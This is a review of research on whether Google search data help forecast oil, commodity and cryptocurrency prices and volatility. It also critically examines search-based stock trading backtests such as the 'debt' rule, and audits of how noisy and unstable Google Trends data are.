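Oil, gold and cryptocurrencies trade on open markets, so forecasters always have the latest price, as they do for shares. Search data therefore have to improve on the naive forecast, which oil economists call the no-change forecast. The studies' results differ sharply, partly because some researchers used a weak version of the no-change forecast and partly because each market has had only a few large booms and crashes.

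### The no-change forecast for oil

Economists usually forecast the monthly average of the oil price, adjusted for inflation, and for years their baseline was the previous month's average. Benmoussa, Ellwanger and Snudden (2020), in *The New Benchmark for Forecasts of the Real Price of Crude Oil*, showed that this baseline is too easy to beat. If oil rises steadily from $60 to $70 during a month, the average is $65, but the next month starts at $70. If daily price changes are unpredictable, the best forecast of next month's average is the last closing price, $70, which is $5 above the baseline forecast.

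The cost of using the average follows from three quantities: the variance of daily price changes (σ²), the number of trading days in a month (n) and the number of months ahead (k). The expected squared errors are

last closing price: σ² × [(k − 1)n + (n + 1)(2n + 1) ÷ 6n]

last monthly average: the same, plus σ² × (n − 1)(2n − 1) ÷ 6n

In a month of 21 trading days, using the closing price cuts the one-month squared error by 46%, from 14.0σ² to 7.5σ². The 6.5σ² difference stays the same at longer horizons while the total error grows, so the percentage reduction falls to 12% at three months, 5% at six and 1% at 24.

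Real prices behaved much as the formula predicts. For West Texas Intermediate, the main US grade of crude, the closing price cut the one-month squared error by 40%. Combining several forecasting models, a popular way to improve oil forecasts, often improves them by 12% or less. Several models that beat the old baseline did not beat the new one. The exception was long-horizon forecasts based on futures prices, which traders agree on today for oil bought later.

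Averaging also makes prices look more predictable than they are. A price rise late in one month lifts that month's average a little and the next month's average a lot. Successive changes in the monthly average therefore have a correlation of about 0.25 even if daily changes are random, and an AR model could use this to explain about 6% of their variance. A search model that includes past average prices gets the same gain. Weekly averages have the same problem. If daily changes are random, forecasting the next five-day average from the last closing price gives a mean squared error about 35% lower than forecasting it from the last average.

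### Oil prices

*Forecasting the real price of oil using online search data* (Fantazzini and Fomichev, 2014) was the first study to use Google searches for this purpose. In out-of-sample tests, models that combined searches with economic figures did best in the short term, and models with search data alone did best at longer horizons, up to 24 months. The advantage of the search models grew with the horizon, especially beyond a year. The long-horizon result is surprising because the usual reasons for expecting searches to help (delays in official figures, buyers' plans and investor attention) do not imply a lead of two years.

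Han, Lv and Yin (2017), in *Can investor attention predict oil prices?*, found the opposite pattern, with search attention having a stronger effect at short horizons. They built an attention index from searches for a broad set of terms related to oil and the wider economy, and it predicted daily and weekly prices both in-sample and out-of-sample. This pattern fits the attention theory better, though short-horizon gains are also the most vulnerable to a weak baseline.

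The most detailed figures come from *Forecasting oil prices with penalized regressions, variance risk premia and Google data* (2022), by Lycheva, Mironenkov, Fantazzini and colleagues. They compared 25 models of the price that US refiners pay for imported crude. They added searches for "crude oil", "petroleum" and "Brent crude" to the standard predictors, which were world oil production, oil stocks and an index of global economic activity based on shipping costs. They first fitted most models on data from May 2007 to July 2015, then forecast up to December 2019.

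The table shows the mean absolute error of several models relative to the no-change forecast, which missed by an average of $3.25 a barrel one month ahead and $14.31 24 months ahead. Ridge regression shrinks coefficients towards zero, as LASSO does, but never drops a predictor.

| Model | 1 month | 6 months | 12 months | 24 months |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LASSO | 1.02 | 1.02 | 1.37 | 1.11 |
| LASSO with searches | 1.07 | 1.12 | 1.32 | 1.03 |
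| Elastic Net | 1.11 | 0.99 | 1.29 | 1.11 |
| Elastic Net with searches | 1.17 | 1.07 | 1.35 | 1.01 |
| Ridge | 2.78 | 1.24 | 1.15 | 0.48 |
| Ridge with searches | 2.67 | 1.18 | 1.16 | 0.51 |

Adding search data made the LASSO and Elastic Net forecasts worse at one and six months and better at 24 months, which partly confirms the 2014 result. But at 24 months, the two models with search data only matched the no-change forecast. Ridge regression had half the error of the no-change forecast at that horizon, and it did slightly better without search data. The evidence for its success is thin, because the 53-month test period contains only two separate 24-month spans. At one month, the same ridge model had nearly three times the error of the no-change forecast.

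Option prices were more useful than searches at six months. Lycheva and colleagues also tested the variance risk premium, the gap between the volatility implied by option prices and the volatility that prices actually showed. An Elastic Net with this predictor had a relative error of 0.87. Replacing implied volatility with the squared monthly change in searches raised the relative error to 1.07. Squaring treats a surge and a collapse in searches the same way, so useful information may have been lost, but a simpler version of the search data did not change the main results.

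To check whether the differences could be due to chance, Lycheva and colleagues removed the worst models one at a time until the errors of the remaining models did not differ significantly. The no-change forecast and nearly all the penalised regressions survived at every horizon. But the procedure did not distinguish well between models. When they compared models by squared error one month ahead, a ridge model with nine times the error of the no-change forecast also survived. With so few months to test, even large differences may not be statistically significant.

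This test also used the weaker kind of baseline, the previous month's average, because the refiners' price is a monthly average. The best one-month model cut the squared error by 2% against that baseline, far less than Benmoussa and colleagues gained by switching to the closing price. Lycheva and colleagues left out 2020 and later years because they judged that the pandemic had changed the oil market too much, so their results can't show whether searches would have helped when oil prices collapsed in spring 2020.

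Other studies disagree even on the direction of the effect. Fiszeder, Fałdziński and Molnár (2023) review this work in *Attention to oil prices and its impact*. In one study they describe, more attention lowered the oil price and accounted for 15% of its long-run movements. Another found a mostly negative relationship, strongest in extreme markets, and a third found that prices and searches influence each other. People look up "oil price" both when fuel becomes expensive and when the market crashes. If a model has a single coefficient for searches, its sign will therefore depend on whether spikes or crashes dominate the sample. One team reported better price predictions after adding searches in six other languages, including Arabic and Persian, to those in English.

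### The volatility of oil and other commodities

Many researchers have instead tried to forecast how much commodity prices will swing. The usual baselines are the HAR model and GARCH, which predicts tomorrow's variance from today's variance and the size of today's price move. In *Google search keywords that best predict energy price volatility*, Afkhami and colleagues (2017) used Granger tests to find the relevant terms among 90 energy-related searches, then selected the combinations that most improved GARCH models of crude oil, petrol, heating oil and natural gas prices. They measured this improvement in-sample, on the same data they used to pick the combinations.

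Out-of-sample evidence for oil is mixed. *The role of investors' fear in crude oil volatility forecasting* tested whether volatility could be predicted from searches for "oil price", trading volume in an oil fund, or the OVX, an index of the volatility implied by oil options. All three predicted volatility in-sample, and volatility also predicted each of them. But none of the three, alone or combined, improved any of the paper's volatility models out of sample. VŠE, co-author Peter Molnár's university in Prague, concluded in its summary *From research* that the relationship was too weak for practical forecasting.

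Liu and colleagues (2022), in *Forecasting the volatility of crude oil futures*, reached a more favourable result. They built a measure of attention from 83 of 519 search terms, and adding it to HAR models improved the forecasts. Some of these models used separate coefficients for calm and turbulent periods. If Liu and colleagues selected the 83 terms using the whole record, the selection introduced look-ahead bias, and a forecaster working at the time might not have obtained the same gain.

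Some studies forecast the OVX itself rather than swings in the oil price. Campos, Cortázar and Reyes (2017), in *Modeling and predicting oil VIX*, found that a HAR model with no other predictors already fitted the index very well. They also found that searches for "oil prices" still helped to predict the index after controlling for financial and economic variables. An options trader could use such a forecast. For forecasts of oil price swings, however, the OVX is the benchmark.

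Few studies have tested metals. Basistha, Kurov and Wolfe (2015), in *Forecasting Commodity Price Volatility with Internet Search Activity*, reported that search data improved out-of-sample forecasts for energy, metals and agriculture. But their later test, described in the previous section, found almost no gain for gold once the model included implied volatility.

Fiszeder and colleagues also studied gold, but they forecast how its price moves with oil and share prices. They used three exchange-traded funds (funds whose own shares trade like a company's), one holding oil contracts, one gold bullion and one shares in large US companies. An investor who owns all three needs to know the covariance of each pair, which is the product of the two funds' volatilities and the correlation between them. The new model let searches for "oil prices" affect the volatilities, correlations and covariances.

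The model also measured volatility from each day's highest and lowest prices:

variance = [ln(high ÷ low)]² ÷ (4 ln 2)

If a fund trades between $100 and $102 in a day, the formula gives a volatility of about 1.2%. A price that swings widely but closes where it started has a daily return of zero, so a model based on closing prices would miss the swing. Fiszeder and colleagues compared their model with three others, one of which used high and low prices but no searches. The new model forecast covariances better than all three, so the gain does not come only from the better measure of volatility. None of the four models used implied volatility, and the study doesn't show whether searches for gold can forecast its price.

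### Cryptocurrency returns and volatility

The best-known evidence that searches predict cryptocurrency returns comes from Liu and Tsyvinski's *Risks and Returns of Cryptocurrency* (2018), which studied weekly Bitcoin returns from January 2011 to May 2018. A rise of one standard deviation in searches for "Bitcoin" was followed by a return 2.3 percentage points higher two weeks later. Bitcoin gained an average of 11.20% in the week after the search measure was in its top fifth, compared with 1.07% after it was in its bottom fifth. When searches for "Bitcoin hack" rose by one standard deviation relative to searches for "Bitcoin", the next week's return was 2.75 points lower. The version published in 2021 again concluded that attention strongly forecasts returns.

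These effects are large in money terms but modest compared with Bitcoin's swings. Its weekly returns had a standard deviation of 16.6%, so the 2.3-point effect implies that searches explained only about 1% to 2% of the variance. Part of the effect may be momentum, since people search more after a price rise, and weeks that followed the highest fifth of past returns had an average gain of 11.22%, almost the same as the figure for searches. A fair baseline should therefore include past returns.

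Returns also varied more after periods of heavy searching. Liu and Tsyvinski report Sharpe ratios of 0.48 after the highest fifth and 0.08 after the lowest, which imply standard deviations of about 23% and 13%.

Bleher and Dimpfl (2019), in *Today I got a million, tomorrow, I don't know*, tested whether searches could predict the returns and volatility of several cryptocurrencies. Using hourly, daily and weekly data, they could not predict returns, but they could predict volatility at all three frequencies, most accurately with weekly data. They first had to develop a method for joining separate Google downloads into consistent series covering several years.

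Weekly averaging also removes noise from past volatility, which improves the baseline, so better accuracy at the weekly frequency doesn't necessarily mean that searches add more there. Past volatility may already contain much of the information in searches, since Aslanidis and colleagues found that volatility influenced searches more than searches influenced volatility. In their survey *Where do we stand in cryptocurrencies economic research?*, Bariviera and Merediz-Solà (2020) cite a study by Andrew Urquhart in which high volatility and trading volume on one day raised attention to Bitcoin the next day. They also cite a 2019 study by Aalborg and colleagues in which searches predicted Bitcoin's trading volume, but no variable, including searches, predicted its returns.

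### A penalised regression for ten coins

Ciganovic and D'Amario (2022), in *Forecasting Cryptocurrencies Log-Returns*, used a much larger set of predictors for ten cryptocurrencies: past returns and trading volumes, 43 Google search series, including "crypto crash" and "coinbase", and the tone of posts on Twitter and Reddit. They used LASSO to select predictors in a vector autoregression covering all ten coins. They fitted the model on daily data from January 2018 to December 2021 and tested it on January 2022.

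The table gives average results across the ten coins. Directional accuracy is the share of days on which the model correctly forecast whether a return would be higher or lower than the previous day's. The RMSE is in percentage points.

| Model | Directional accuracy, one day ahead | RMSE, one day ahead | RMSE, four days ahead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Penalised, without searches or social media | 34.0% | 8.9 | 7.4 |
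| Penalised, with searches | not reported | 8.2 | 7.0 |
| Penalised, with searches and social media | 54.8% | 8.4 | 6.5 |
| Bayesian vector autoregression | 48.9% | 4.8 | 4.7 |

Searches cut the RMSE of the penalised model by about 8% one day ahead. But the Bayesian model, which shrinks its coefficients in a different way, had a far smaller error than any penalised version. Ciganovic and D'Amario report that the difference was not statistically significant. They did not test the simplest baseline, a forecast of zero every day, which might have done about as well as the Bayesian model. The penalised model forecast movements in the price of Tether, a coin designed to stay worth one dollar, when the price hardly moved. Its one-day error for Tether was 0.55 points, compared with 0.03 for the Bayesian model.

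The directional results look better but are no more convincing. An accuracy of 54.8% corresponds to 137 correct forecasts out of 250, and 48.9% to 137 out of 280. The two models were therefore right equally often, and Ciganovic and D'Amario seem to have scored the Bayesian model on more days. The measure is also easy to do well on. If daily returns were random, a forecaster who always predicted a lower return after an above-average one, and a higher return after a below-average one, would be right about three times in four.

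Ciganovic and D'Amario found no Granger causality from searches or social media to returns. They used the full record, test month included, to choose how many past days the model would draw on, which is a mild form of look-ahead bias. The short test period is a more basic weakness. It covers a single month, in which Bitcoin lost nearly a fifth of its value, so the test doesn't measure how the model would do in a rising market.

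### Why the crypto studies disagree

Differences in data frequency do not fully explain the disagreement, because searches predicted weekly returns in Liu and Tsyvinski's study but not in Bleher and Dimpfl's. One might expect searches to predict less well in daily data, which contain more noise. Of the 98 papers in Bariviera and Merediz-Solà's survey, 81% used daily data and 3% used weekly data.

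The sample period matters more. Liu and Tsyvinski's record begins in 2011, when Bitcoin was tiny and few people traded it, and ends a few months after the boom of 2017. Their averages for different periods imply that Bitcoin gained about 6% a week until July 2013 and 2.4% a week afterwards. In a sample dominated by booms, high search interest will mostly coincide with rising prices, so the estimated effect will be positive. Kristoufek found the opposite effect when the price was below its trend, so a sample with more slumps could give a weaker or even negative estimate.

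Results for other coins are less stable than those for Bitcoin. For Ethereum, which had less than three years of data, searches predicted returns one, three and six weeks ahead, but not two, four or five. A real effect of attention would be unlikely to appear and disappear from week to week, so chance probably explains some of this pattern.

The results also depend on how researchers tested their models. Liu and Tsyvinski estimated their relationships from the whole record, which no one had in 2013. Estimation error alone would not have removed the effect, since with 200 weeks of data it lowers the variance explained by only about 0.5 percentage points, but a change in the relationship could have. Bariviera and Merediz-Solà cite evidence that Bitcoin's price was predictable at first and then became less so, as the efficient-market argument would suggest. A study that finds no predictability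 in a few hundred weeks is also inconclusive, because an effect that explains 1% to 2% of the variance is hard to distinguish from chance in a sample of that size.

### Cryptocurrencies after 2021

The newest test, *Predictive sorting of cryptocurrencies based on fundamentals and sentiment* (Guidolin and Ionta, 2026), covers years that the earlier ones missed. It used data from August 2015 to April 2025 to forecast the returns of 40 cryptocurrencies from the number of active users, the computing power behind the coins, and Google searches. All three predictors performed well in a rolling out-of-sample test, so Google searches still seemed useful in a sample that included the boom and crash of 2021 and 2022.

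For each predictor, including search volume, Guidolin and Ionta built a portfolio of coins whose returns tracked it, then made forecasts from the portfolio instead of the predictor itself. Because the portfolio's returns come from the coins, momentum may account for some of its success. The 40 coins also provide much less evidence than 40 independent tests would, because most cryptocurrencies rise and fall with Bitcoin.

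They also measured the forecasts' value to an investor with the certainty equivalent return, the guaranteed return that the investor would find as attractive as the risky strategy. It was often well above the return on safe assets, but safe assets were easy to beat in this period. Bitcoin's price rose several hundredfold, so simply holding it would also have done very well. The value of the search data is the difference between the strategy's certainty equivalent return with the data and without it.

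Exchange-traded funds that hold Bitcoin directly began trading in the United States in January 2024 and made it easier for pension funds and other institutions to invest. Only 16 of the 117 months in Guidolin and Ionta's sample come after that date, so a result for the whole period gives little evidence about the market since. The funds could make searches less useful for forecasting, because searches come mainly from private investors. If private investors are the main buyers of the funds, searches could remain predictive but for different terms, as people look up a fund's ticker instead of "Bitcoin". To test this, researchers would need to choose their terms and fit their models on data up to 2023, then compare forecasts with and without searches for later years.

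## Simulated trading on search data

Some researchers have tested whether trading on search data would have been profitable by using backtests, which simulate how a trading rule would have performed on past prices. A backtest turns each forecast into a decision to buy or sell. Researchers can easily try many rules and report the best one, and much of the argument over search data is about how much of the simulated profits this explains.

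### The "debt" rule

The best-known rule comes from a paper that Tobias Preis, Helen Susannah Moat and Eugene Stanley published in April 2013. It traded the Dow Jones Industrial Average, an index of 30 large US companies, using one search term at a time. Alpha Architect's *Quantifying Trading Behavior in Financial Markets Using Google Trends* (2013), an investment firm's blog post named after the paper, lists the steps for the term "debt":

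1. At the end of Sunday, take the US search index for the week just ended.
2. Compare it with the average of the three weeks before.
3. If it is higher, sell the Dow at the close of the week's first trading day, usually Monday, and buy it back at the same point a week later.
4. If it is lower, buy the Dow on Monday and sell it a week later.

Step 3 is a short sale, in which a trader borrows shares, sells them and buys them back later, making money if the price has fallen. The rule is based on the assumption that worried investors look for information before they sell, so a rise in searches should come before a fall in prices.

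Suppose the index for "debt" was 40, 44 and 42 in three successive weeks and is 45 this week. This is above the earlier weeks' average of 42, so a trader following the rule sells the Dow short at Monday's close of 10,000. If the Dow closes at 9,800 the next Monday, the trader gains 2%, and if it closes at 10,200, the trader loses 2%. In that second week the search index slips to 43, below the previous three weeks' average of 43.7, so the trader buys the Dow at that Monday's close.

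Preis, Moat and Stanley tested the rule with 98 search terms, most of them related to finance, from 5 January 2004 to 22 February 2011. The most profitable term was "debt", with a gain of 326%. *Google Trends foretells stock movements, study reports* (2013), a news agency's account of the paper, compares this with 16% for buying the Dow and holding it, and 33% for a rule based on the Dow's own past movements. Both the purchases and the short sales made money. Worldwide searches gave lower returns than US searches.

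### Trading costs and the price formula

The simulation left out trading costs, although the strategy required up to two trades a week, one to close the old position and one to open the new one. Challet and Bel Hadj Ayed estimated in 2013 that a cost of 0.02% per trade would reduce the performance of any search term by about 20% over eight years. Over the 372 weeks of the original test, the same cost would cut the gain for "debt" from 326% to about 267%.

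The formula for short sales also slightly overstated the result, because it multiplied the portfolio's value by the old price divided by the new one. In the example above, this gives 10,000 ÷ 9,800, a gain of 2.04%, whereas a real short sale earns 2.00%. When the Dow rises to 10,200, the formula gives a loss of 1.96% instead of 2.00%. The error is about the square of the week's price change and always raises the calculated return. With typical weekly changes of 2.5% and short sales in half the weeks, it would have added about 12% to the final value of the portfolio.

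Correcting for both would leave a gain of about 225%, still far above the 16% from holding the Dow. A trader with low costs could have made money by trading on searches for "debt", but only if they had known in 2004 to choose that word.

### Illnesses, cars and arcade games

Some of the other successful words had no obvious connection with shares. Wesley Gray, who wrote the Alpha Architect post, noticed that "color", "restaurant", "religion" and "cancer" also did well, and called the study "data-mining on steroids". In the original paper, "debt" had a t-statistic of 2.3 and "color" came second with 2.2. The t-statistic measures how far an average return is from zero, given how much the returns vary:

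t = (average return ÷ standard deviation of returns) × √(number of returns)

For terms with no predictive power, t varies around zero with a standard deviation of about 1, so it falls outside the range from −1.96 to 1.96 about 5% of the time.

Challet and Bel Hadj Ayed compared the finance terms with placebo terms, words that should not predict share prices. They collected search data for 200 illnesses, 100 classic cars and 100 arcade games, all known before 2004. They then applied the rule with a ten-week average to a fund that tracks the S&P 500, buying or selling at Monday's close and ending the trade at Friday's. The table gives the three highest t-statistics in each group. In the last column, the rule lost money, so a trader who did the opposite would have gained before costs.

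| Group | Best results | Worst results |
|---|---|---|
| Illnesses | bone cancer 2.4, gout 2.2, alopecia 2.2 | multiple sclerosis −2.1, muscle cramps −1.9, premenstrual syndrome −1.8 |
| Classic cars | Shelby GT 500 2.4, Alfa Romeo Spider 1.7, Iso Grifo 1.7 | Chevrolet Impala −1.9, Triumph 2000 −1.9, Jaguar E-type −1.7 |
| Arcade games | Moon Patrol 2.7, Crystal Castles 2.4, Street Fighter 2.3 | Moon Buggy −2.1, Bubbles −2.0, Rampage −1.7 |
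| Original terms | investment 2.0, Nasdaq 2.0, bonds 1.9 | labor −1.5, housing −1.2, success −1.2 |

Each placebo group produced a better term than the original list. "Debt" did not make the top three once the index and trading days changed. When Challet and Bel Hadj Ayed varied the averaging period from 2 to 30 weeks, the t-statistic for "debt" was typically between 1 and 2. "Moon Patrol" had higher and steadier results over the same range, and they attributed this to chance.

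The placebo test used a different index, trading week and averaging period from the original, but a real link between worry about debt and share prices should hold despite such small changes.

### How the best of 98 terms misleads

Trying 98 terms almost guarantees that one will look good. Bailey, Borwein and colleagues (2014), in *Pseudo-Mathematics and Financial Charlatanism*, give a formula for the average size of the best result among N independent strategies that have no skill:

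expected best ≈ 0.423 × z(1 − 1/N) + 0.577 × z(1 − 1/(N × e))

Here z(p) is the value that a standard normal variable stays below with probability p, and e is about 2.718. With 98 terms the two values of z are 2.32 and 2.67, so the expected best t-statistic is

0.423 × 2.32 + 0.577 × 2.67 ≈ 2.5

The published figure for "debt" was 2.3. A single useless term has about a 1% chance of exceeding 2.3, but the chance that at least one of 98 will is 1 − 0.989⁹⁸, or about 65%. The formula also fits the placebo results, giving 2.8 for the 200 illnesses and 2.5 for each group of 100, against actual bests of 2.4, 2.4 and 2.7.

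The same calculation can be done with gains instead of t-statistics. If weekly returns have a standard deviation of 2.5%, about the same as the Dow's, a t-statistic of 2.5 over 372 weeks corresponds to a gain of roughly 240%. The 326% gain for "debt" is somewhat better than luck would usually give. It implies a t-statistic of about 3.0, and there is a 12% chance that at least one of 98 useless terms would reach that. This is still weak evidence, especially as the researchers could also choose the length of the average.

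The formula assumes that the terms are independent. Searches for related words, such as "stocks" and "portfolio", rise and fall together, so the 98 terms amount to fewer than 98 independent trials. If they were equivalent to 30 independent terms, the expected best result would fall to about 2.1.

Bailey and colleagues also show that a separate test period does not fully solve the problem. If researchers try many rules and report only the one that passes, the test period becomes part of the selection. Readers therefore need to know how many rules the researchers tried, but few papers report it.

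### Information from later years

The choice of terms also introduced look-ahead bias. Preis, Moat and Stanley judged how relevant each word was to finance by how often it appeared in the *Financial Times* from August 2004 to June 2011. Some terms came from Google Sets, a service that suggested related words. Challet and Bel Hadj Ayed (2014), in *Do Google Trend data contain more predictability than price returns?*, entered "finance" and got "debt" among the suggestions. But Google Sets could only suggest words related to finance at the time of the request, and "debt" was a more obvious choice after the financial crisis than before it.

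According to Challet and Bel Hadj Ayed, Google updated the search data only every few months, at irregular intervals, until August 2008, so nobody could have followed the rule for most of its first four and a half years. Preis dates the download to April 2011, after the test period had ended. The later scaling of the index hardly affects the rule, which compares the index only with its own recent values.

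To avoid relying on one lucky term or setting, Challet and Bel Hadj Ayed averaged the positions across all terms in each group and across averaging periods of 1 to 100 weeks. After costs of 0.02% per trade, the original finance terms made a small profit, with an annual Sharpe ratio of 0.12 and a t-statistic of 0.37. The profit stopped growing in 2011, when the original test period ended.

### The case for a real signal

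In *Searching Choices* (2016), Moat, Preis and two colleagues defended the signal by pointing out that words more closely connected to finance were more strongly related to later market moves. Luck in picking the best of 98 terms cannot explain this pattern, because it runs across the whole list. Challet and Bel Hadj Ayed also saw a trace of it in the t-statistics of the finance terms, which leaned towards positive values. However, using later newspapers to judge relevance weakens this evidence. A word that became common in the financial press because of the 2008 crash would count as relevant, and searches for it probably rose during the crash.

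A related study by Moat's team used views of Wikipedia pages from December 2007 to April 2012. Rules based on views of the pages about the Dow's 30 companies earned significantly higher returns than 10,000 rules that traded at random. Views of pages about actors and filmmakers, used as a placebo, showed no such relationship, and neither did the number of edits to the company pages. This design is better than the original study's, but the test period starts just before the crash, and many similar rules can profit from the same long fall in prices.

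*Searching Choices* suggests that loss aversion, the tendency to mind losses more than missed gains, might explain the pattern. People would put more effort into research before selling at a low price than before buying, so searches would rise before prices fall. Moat and her colleagues say testing this will require further experiments.

Challet and Bel Hadj Ayed also believed that search data contained some signal. In 2013, their own trading software found nothing useful in any of the four groups of terms but made steady profits with other keywords and assets. They gave the details only in an internal report of Encelade Capital, a firm Challet was affiliated with, so readers of the paper could not check which choices produced the profits.

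### Searches against past prices

Because searches respond to price changes, even a profitable search rule may only be following price trends indirectly. In their 2014 paper, Challet and Bel Hadj Ayed therefore ran the same machine-learning program on past returns alone, search data alone, and both together. The program traded S&P 100 stocks, and the search data covered company names, tickers and a few other simple terms. The table gives the average results after costs of 0.02% per trade.

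| Inputs | Weekly return | Annual return ÷ volatility | t-statistic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Past returns | 0.169% | 0.92 | 2.72 |
| Searches | 0.183% | 0.99 | 2.93 |
| Both | 0.171% | 0.92 | 2.73 |

The three versions earned about 9% a year, and the returns of the search and past-returns versions did not differ significantly (p = 0.72). Adding search data to past returns raised the weekly return by only 0.002 percentage points.

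One possible reason is that the program learned to follow general market trends regardless of its inputs. To check, Challet and Bel Hadj Ayed reduced each input to whether it was above or below its recent median. The program then did worse with searches than with past returns, but other machine-learning methods gave the opposite result. The researchers also warned that the profits were probably too high, because the test used methods and computing power that traders did not have for most of the period. This bias affects all three versions, so the comparison between them is more reliable than the profits.

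### Topics instead of hand-picked words

In *Quantifying the semantics of search behavior before stock market moves* (2014), Chester Curme, Preis, Stanley and Moat tried to remove the researcher's judgement from the choice of search terms. They used the text of Wikipedia to sort words into topics by meaning, such as food, architecture or cricket. They then tested a simple weekly trading rule on the S&P 500, using US searches for thousands of these words from 2004 to 2012. Testing whole topics reduces the influence of any single word that did well by chance. According to the University of Warwick's *Google searches hold key to future market crashes*, only business and politics gave returns significantly higher than random trading. Prices tended to fall after searches on these topics rose, as they did with "debt".

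The relationship had weakened by the end of the period. Curme and his colleagues suggested that automated traders had begun to use internet data, as one would expect in an efficient market. Preis had warned in 2013, in the Science News article *Web searches for money words anticipate market moves*, that the signal could become useless once many people knew of it.

The finance terms had already stopped making money when the "debt" paper appeared in April 2013, so publication does not seem to have destroyed the signal. Traders might have found the pattern independently, but it is at least as plausible that the rule was overfitted or stopped working because the crisis ended. A rule that gained by short selling in 2008 would have had few chances to do so again in the rising market that followed.

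### Choosing new terms every week

Zhong and Raghib (2019), in *Revisiting the use of web search data for stock market movements*, accepted that individual terms stop working and built a trading rule that reselects them each week. The rule used Google Correlate to find up to 100 terms whose search volumes over the previous four years had most closely matched the Dow two weeks later. It removed the least useful, fitted a linear regression on the rest, and bought or sold the Dow for a week according to the predicted direction. The rule chose terms using only earlier data, so it avoids the hindsight in the original list.

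The simulation ran from 6 January 2008 to 26 March 2017, when the Google Correlate data ended. Zhong and Raghib compared their rule with the "debt" rule, a 2015 rule by Raphael Heiberger that used company names, and a rule by Kristoufek that held less of the shares people searched for most. They also estimated how often random decisions would have done better.

| Strategy | Gain | Chance that random decisions do better |
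|---|---|---|
| Holding the Dow | 61% | not reported |
| "Debt" rule | 95% | 12% |
| Company names | 81% | 12% |
| Holding less of the most-searched shares | 96% | 25% |
| New terms every week | 499% | 0.09% |

The "debt" rule made most of its money between late 2008 and mid-2010, within the original test period, and little after 2012. Zhong and Raghib nevertheless say their paper independently replicates Preis, Moat and Stanley, on the grounds that finance-related searches again predicted the market. Their program had no information about what the search terms meant, but it tended to keep those that 100 paid raters judged to be related to finance, such as "Wells Fargo Bank".

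A gain of 499% is hard to explain by chance alone if Zhong and Raghib tried only this rule. But they tried four lengths of history and kept the one with the best return in an early part of the simulation, and the 499% includes that part. They left out trading costs, taxes and dividends. Costs of 0.02% per trade would reduce the gain to about 390%. Much of the profit from short sales came from market falls in 2008, 2010, 2011 and 2015.

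The comparison also lacks the most useful baseline, the same regression fitted on past prices alone. Random trading is easier to beat because it bets against a rising market half the time. Challet and Bel Hadj Ayed found in a 2014 test that past prices did about as well as searches, so part of the 499% could come from the program following price trends.

### Trading on unemployment searches

Bock (2018), in *Quantifying macroeconomic expectations in stock markets using Google Trends*, did include a version of his trading rule without searches. The rule with searches forecasts the US unemployment rate from the previous month's rate and the previous month's searches for one term. Fifteen trading days before the official figure comes out, it buys the S&P 500 if the forecast shows unemployment falling and sells short if the forecast shows it rising, unless the rise appears to be slowing. The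 simulation covered 16 March 2007 to 29 December 2017.

Bock tested 34 terms and categories. Searches for "laid off" improved the unemployment forecasts most, cutting the squared error by 25%. The rule using these searches gained 445%, compared with 92% for holding the index. The same rule without search data gained 211%, so the unemployment figures alone produced a large part of the profit. All the active strategies avoided heavy losses in the financial crisis, but only the "laid off" version kept gaining as the market recovered.

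Bock ignored trading costs, which matter less because the rule trades at most 24 times a year. At 0.02% per trade, they would reduce the final value by about 5%. The choice of term is a bigger concern, because he picked "laid off" as the best term based on its forecasts over the whole test period, which an investor in 2007 could not have done. The version using the search category for jobs earned 108 percentage points less than the version without searches. Bock also used unemployment figures downloaded in March 2018, which include revisions that investors did not have at the time.

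Taken together, the 34 search-based rules earned significantly more than the rule without searches (p < 0.03). But all 34 use the same past unemployment rates and trade the same index on the same dates, so their results are far from independent. Bock then varied the models to get 544 versions of the rule and compared their forecast errors with their profits. More accurate versions tended to earn more, but the rank correlation between error and profit was only −0.15, so accuracy accounted for about 2% of the variation in the profit rankings.

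## Audits of the search data

Most of the tests above assumed the search index was accurate. Other researchers have checked the index by downloading the same series several times and by comparing old downloads with new ones. They found random error, which was small for popular terms and large for rare ones, and they found that Google had several times changed its figures for past weeks.

### Repeated downloads of the same query

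Cebrián and Domenech (2022), in *Is Google Trends a quality data source?*, repeated the queries from a published study of tourism in four Austrian cities. Each query covered English-language travel searches from June 2010 to February 2017. The researchers downloaded the data on 4 and 5 February 2021, then weekly from 11 February to 4 March. Because the search period had ended years earlier, a fixed archive would have returned the same numbers each time. They also fitted a model of tourist arrivals with the data from each of the six downloads and compared the forecasts.

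| City | Correlation of later downloads with the first | Gap between highest and lowest forecast, one month ahead | Gap as share of average monthly arrivals |
|---|---|---|---|
| Graz | 0.79–0.91 | 2,681 | 5.1% |
| Innsbruck | 0.85–0.91 | 2,196 | 2.8% |
| Salzburg | 0.90–0.94 | 5,949 | 4.3% |
| Vienna | 0.91–0.92 | 3,894 | 0.7% |

The gaps come entirely from the day of the download, since the model, the period and the tourist figures stayed the same. For Graz, data downloaded one day after the first download had a correlation of 0.91 with it, and data downloaded two weeks or more after it had a correlation of about 0.8. Fully independent samples would differ by about the same amount however many days separated them, so Google may replace its sample gradually.

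In other measurements, the agreement between repeated downloads varies with the popularity of the term. *Simulating the inconsistencies of Google Trends data*, a second paper by Cebrián and Domenech, cites two of these. D'Amuri and Marcucci downloaded searches for "jobs" 24 times and found correlations of at least 0.99 between downloads. Another team downloaded searches for "Chevrolet" 50 times and found an average standard deviation above 15%. Medeiros and Pires (2021), in *The Proper Use of Google Trends in Forecasting Models*, compared three downloads of "GDP growth" for 2009 to 2019 and found correlations of 0.50 to 0.56 in Brazil and 0.52 to 0.66 in the United States. York ran the widest check, in *Using Google Trends Data for Global Research*, drawing dozens of samples for each of 6,800 queries, and found more noise in places with smaller populations and less internet use.

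### Why rare searches give noisier data

The number of searches for a term in Google's sample varies by chance. For a term that makes up a small share of all searches, the typical error is roughly

relative error ≈ 1 ÷ √(number of searches for the term in the sample)

If the sample contains 2,000 searches for a term in a week, the error is about 2%. With 200 searches it is 7%, and with 20 it is 22%. At 20 searches, a term could easily show 80 one week and 100 the next even if interest in it had not changed.

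Splitting the data more finely also increases the error. A day has about a seventh of a week's searches, so its error is about 2.6 times as large. *Constructing Daily Economic Sentiment Indices Based on Google Trends* (2020) found substantial noise in data for small countries and US states. The published version, *Obtaining consistent time series from Google Trends* (Eichenauer, Indergand and colleagues, 2021), adds that daily data fail to capture long-run trends. A researcher who joins daily windows into one long series, as several cryptocurrency studies do, can therefore get a different trend from the one in Google's monthly data.

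Two downloads of the same query share the real movements in searches but not the noise, so their correlation measures how much of the index is real:

correlation between downloads = variance of real movements ÷ (variance of real movements + variance of noise)

A correlation of 0.50, as for "GDP growth" in Brazil, means that half of the variance in a single download is noise.

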